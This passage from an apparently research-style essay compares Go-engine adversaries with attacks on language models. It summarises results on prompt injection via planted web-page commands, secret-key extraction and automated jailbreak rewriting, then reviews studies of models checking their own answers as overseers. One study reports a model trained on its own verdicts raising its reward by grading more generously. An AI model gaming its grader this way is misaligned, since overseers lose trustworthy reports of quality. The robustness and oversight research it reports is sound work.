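| Questions about a web page with planted commands | o1 models | attacks' success fell to zero in most settings |
| Following a main instruction despite a planted one | QwQ-32B | resistance rose from about 35% to 75% |
| Keeping a secret key | QwQ-32B | resistance rose from about 60% to 80% |
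| Refusing harmful requests that an attacker program rewrites | o1 models | attacker still succeeded within a few tries |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | refusals stayed at about 70% |

In all the successes, the model can check its answer as it reasons against a clear rule, often one stated in the prompt. Harmful requests are often ambiguous, and an attacker can rephrase one as a general question that the model's policy allows. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these failures to disagreement between the policy and the program that scored the answers. This is plausible, but it also means that longer reasoning does not settle cases where the standard is unclear.

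Forty human testers found o1-preview harder to attack when it reasoned more, but the effect levelled off. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. When Zaremba and colleagues tried the successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and between 19% and 21% worked at the top three.

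Most of these attackers were much weaker than the ring adversary. The attacker program, for example, had at most 25 attempts. The attack most similar to the ring adversary's had access to the model's weights and optimised the numbers that represent a few words of input. More reasoning helped against it in almost every task, but an attacker who could optimise enough of these inputs often succeeded even with the longest reasoning tested. As in Go, extra computation made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

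*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation helps more when a model is already fairly robust and when the attacked inputs resemble its training data, an explanation that would fit both fields. Rings were rare in KataGo's training games, so by this explanation extra search should help least against them. Longer reasoning can also leave ordinary errors in place. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models graded work against written criteria and, even at high reasoning effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a quite different kind of judge.

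### A model that checks its own answers

Most of these measurements compare separate models, but KataGo's search and iterated amplification use copies of the student as its overseer. Tests in which a model checks its own answers are closer to that setup.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. It defines a checker's gain as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose 60% of answers are correct and the checker accepts 90% of these. If it also accepts half the wrong answers, 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 points. If it instead accepts 90% of the wrong answers, the gain is zero.

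Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. When the checker was a separate model, it accepted more wrong answers the more similar it was to the model it checked. Shared errors may explain only part of the weak result for self-checking, because newer reasoning models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

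Gains also depended on the type of task, and were smaller for questions of factual knowledge than for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. The earlier survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available.

Self-checking sometimes fails even when the model has the knowledge to correct the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserted errors into models' own answers and found that models failed to correct, on average, 64.5% of the errors they could correct when the same text came from someone else. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that this figure covers 14 open models without reasoning training, and proposes reviewing the answer in a fresh session so that the model no longer treats the text as its own. Such a review resembles a fresh call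 in iterated amplification and should help when the model can recognise the error.

Checking an answer in a fresh session does not reliably catch an error that the model would make again. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small open models questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the others, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient it was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A model that accepted 60% of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

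Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much either. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. After five rounds of using its own verdicts as feedback, the model had accepted a wrong answer to between 67% and 96% of the problems it initially got wrong, depending on the dataset, and had reached the right answer to at most 5.9%.

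Jin and colleagues had more success when they split the task, much as the counting procedure for rings does. The model identifies a small visible difference between its answer and a rival one, such as which side of the body shows a finding. A fresh call to the same model then looks for that feature without seeing either answer. In a first trial, this caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The full method's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that only hides the answer. These results support the argument that splitting a task well can avoid a shared error, although the check in the first trial missed most of the wrongly accepted answers.

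A model can also miss its own errors because they are hard to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's solutions to advanced maths problems. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but all three models also detected errors by Claude, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two. The correction by Jin and colleagues matters because a comparison that ignores the difficulty of each model's errors could mistake hard-to-find errors for shared ones.

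Their five-round loop never changes the model's weights, so it resembles repeated search more than training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) does train a model on its own verdicts. Because the same weights write and grade the answers, the model can raise its reward by grading more generously instead of answering better, and when nothing counteracted this, its answers got worse. KataGo's value head could not drift this way because it learned from the results of finished games. Of these experiments, *Soft-SVeRL* is the closest to a student overseen by copies of itself, but its overseer judges directly, whereas iterated amplification would split the question among several calls.
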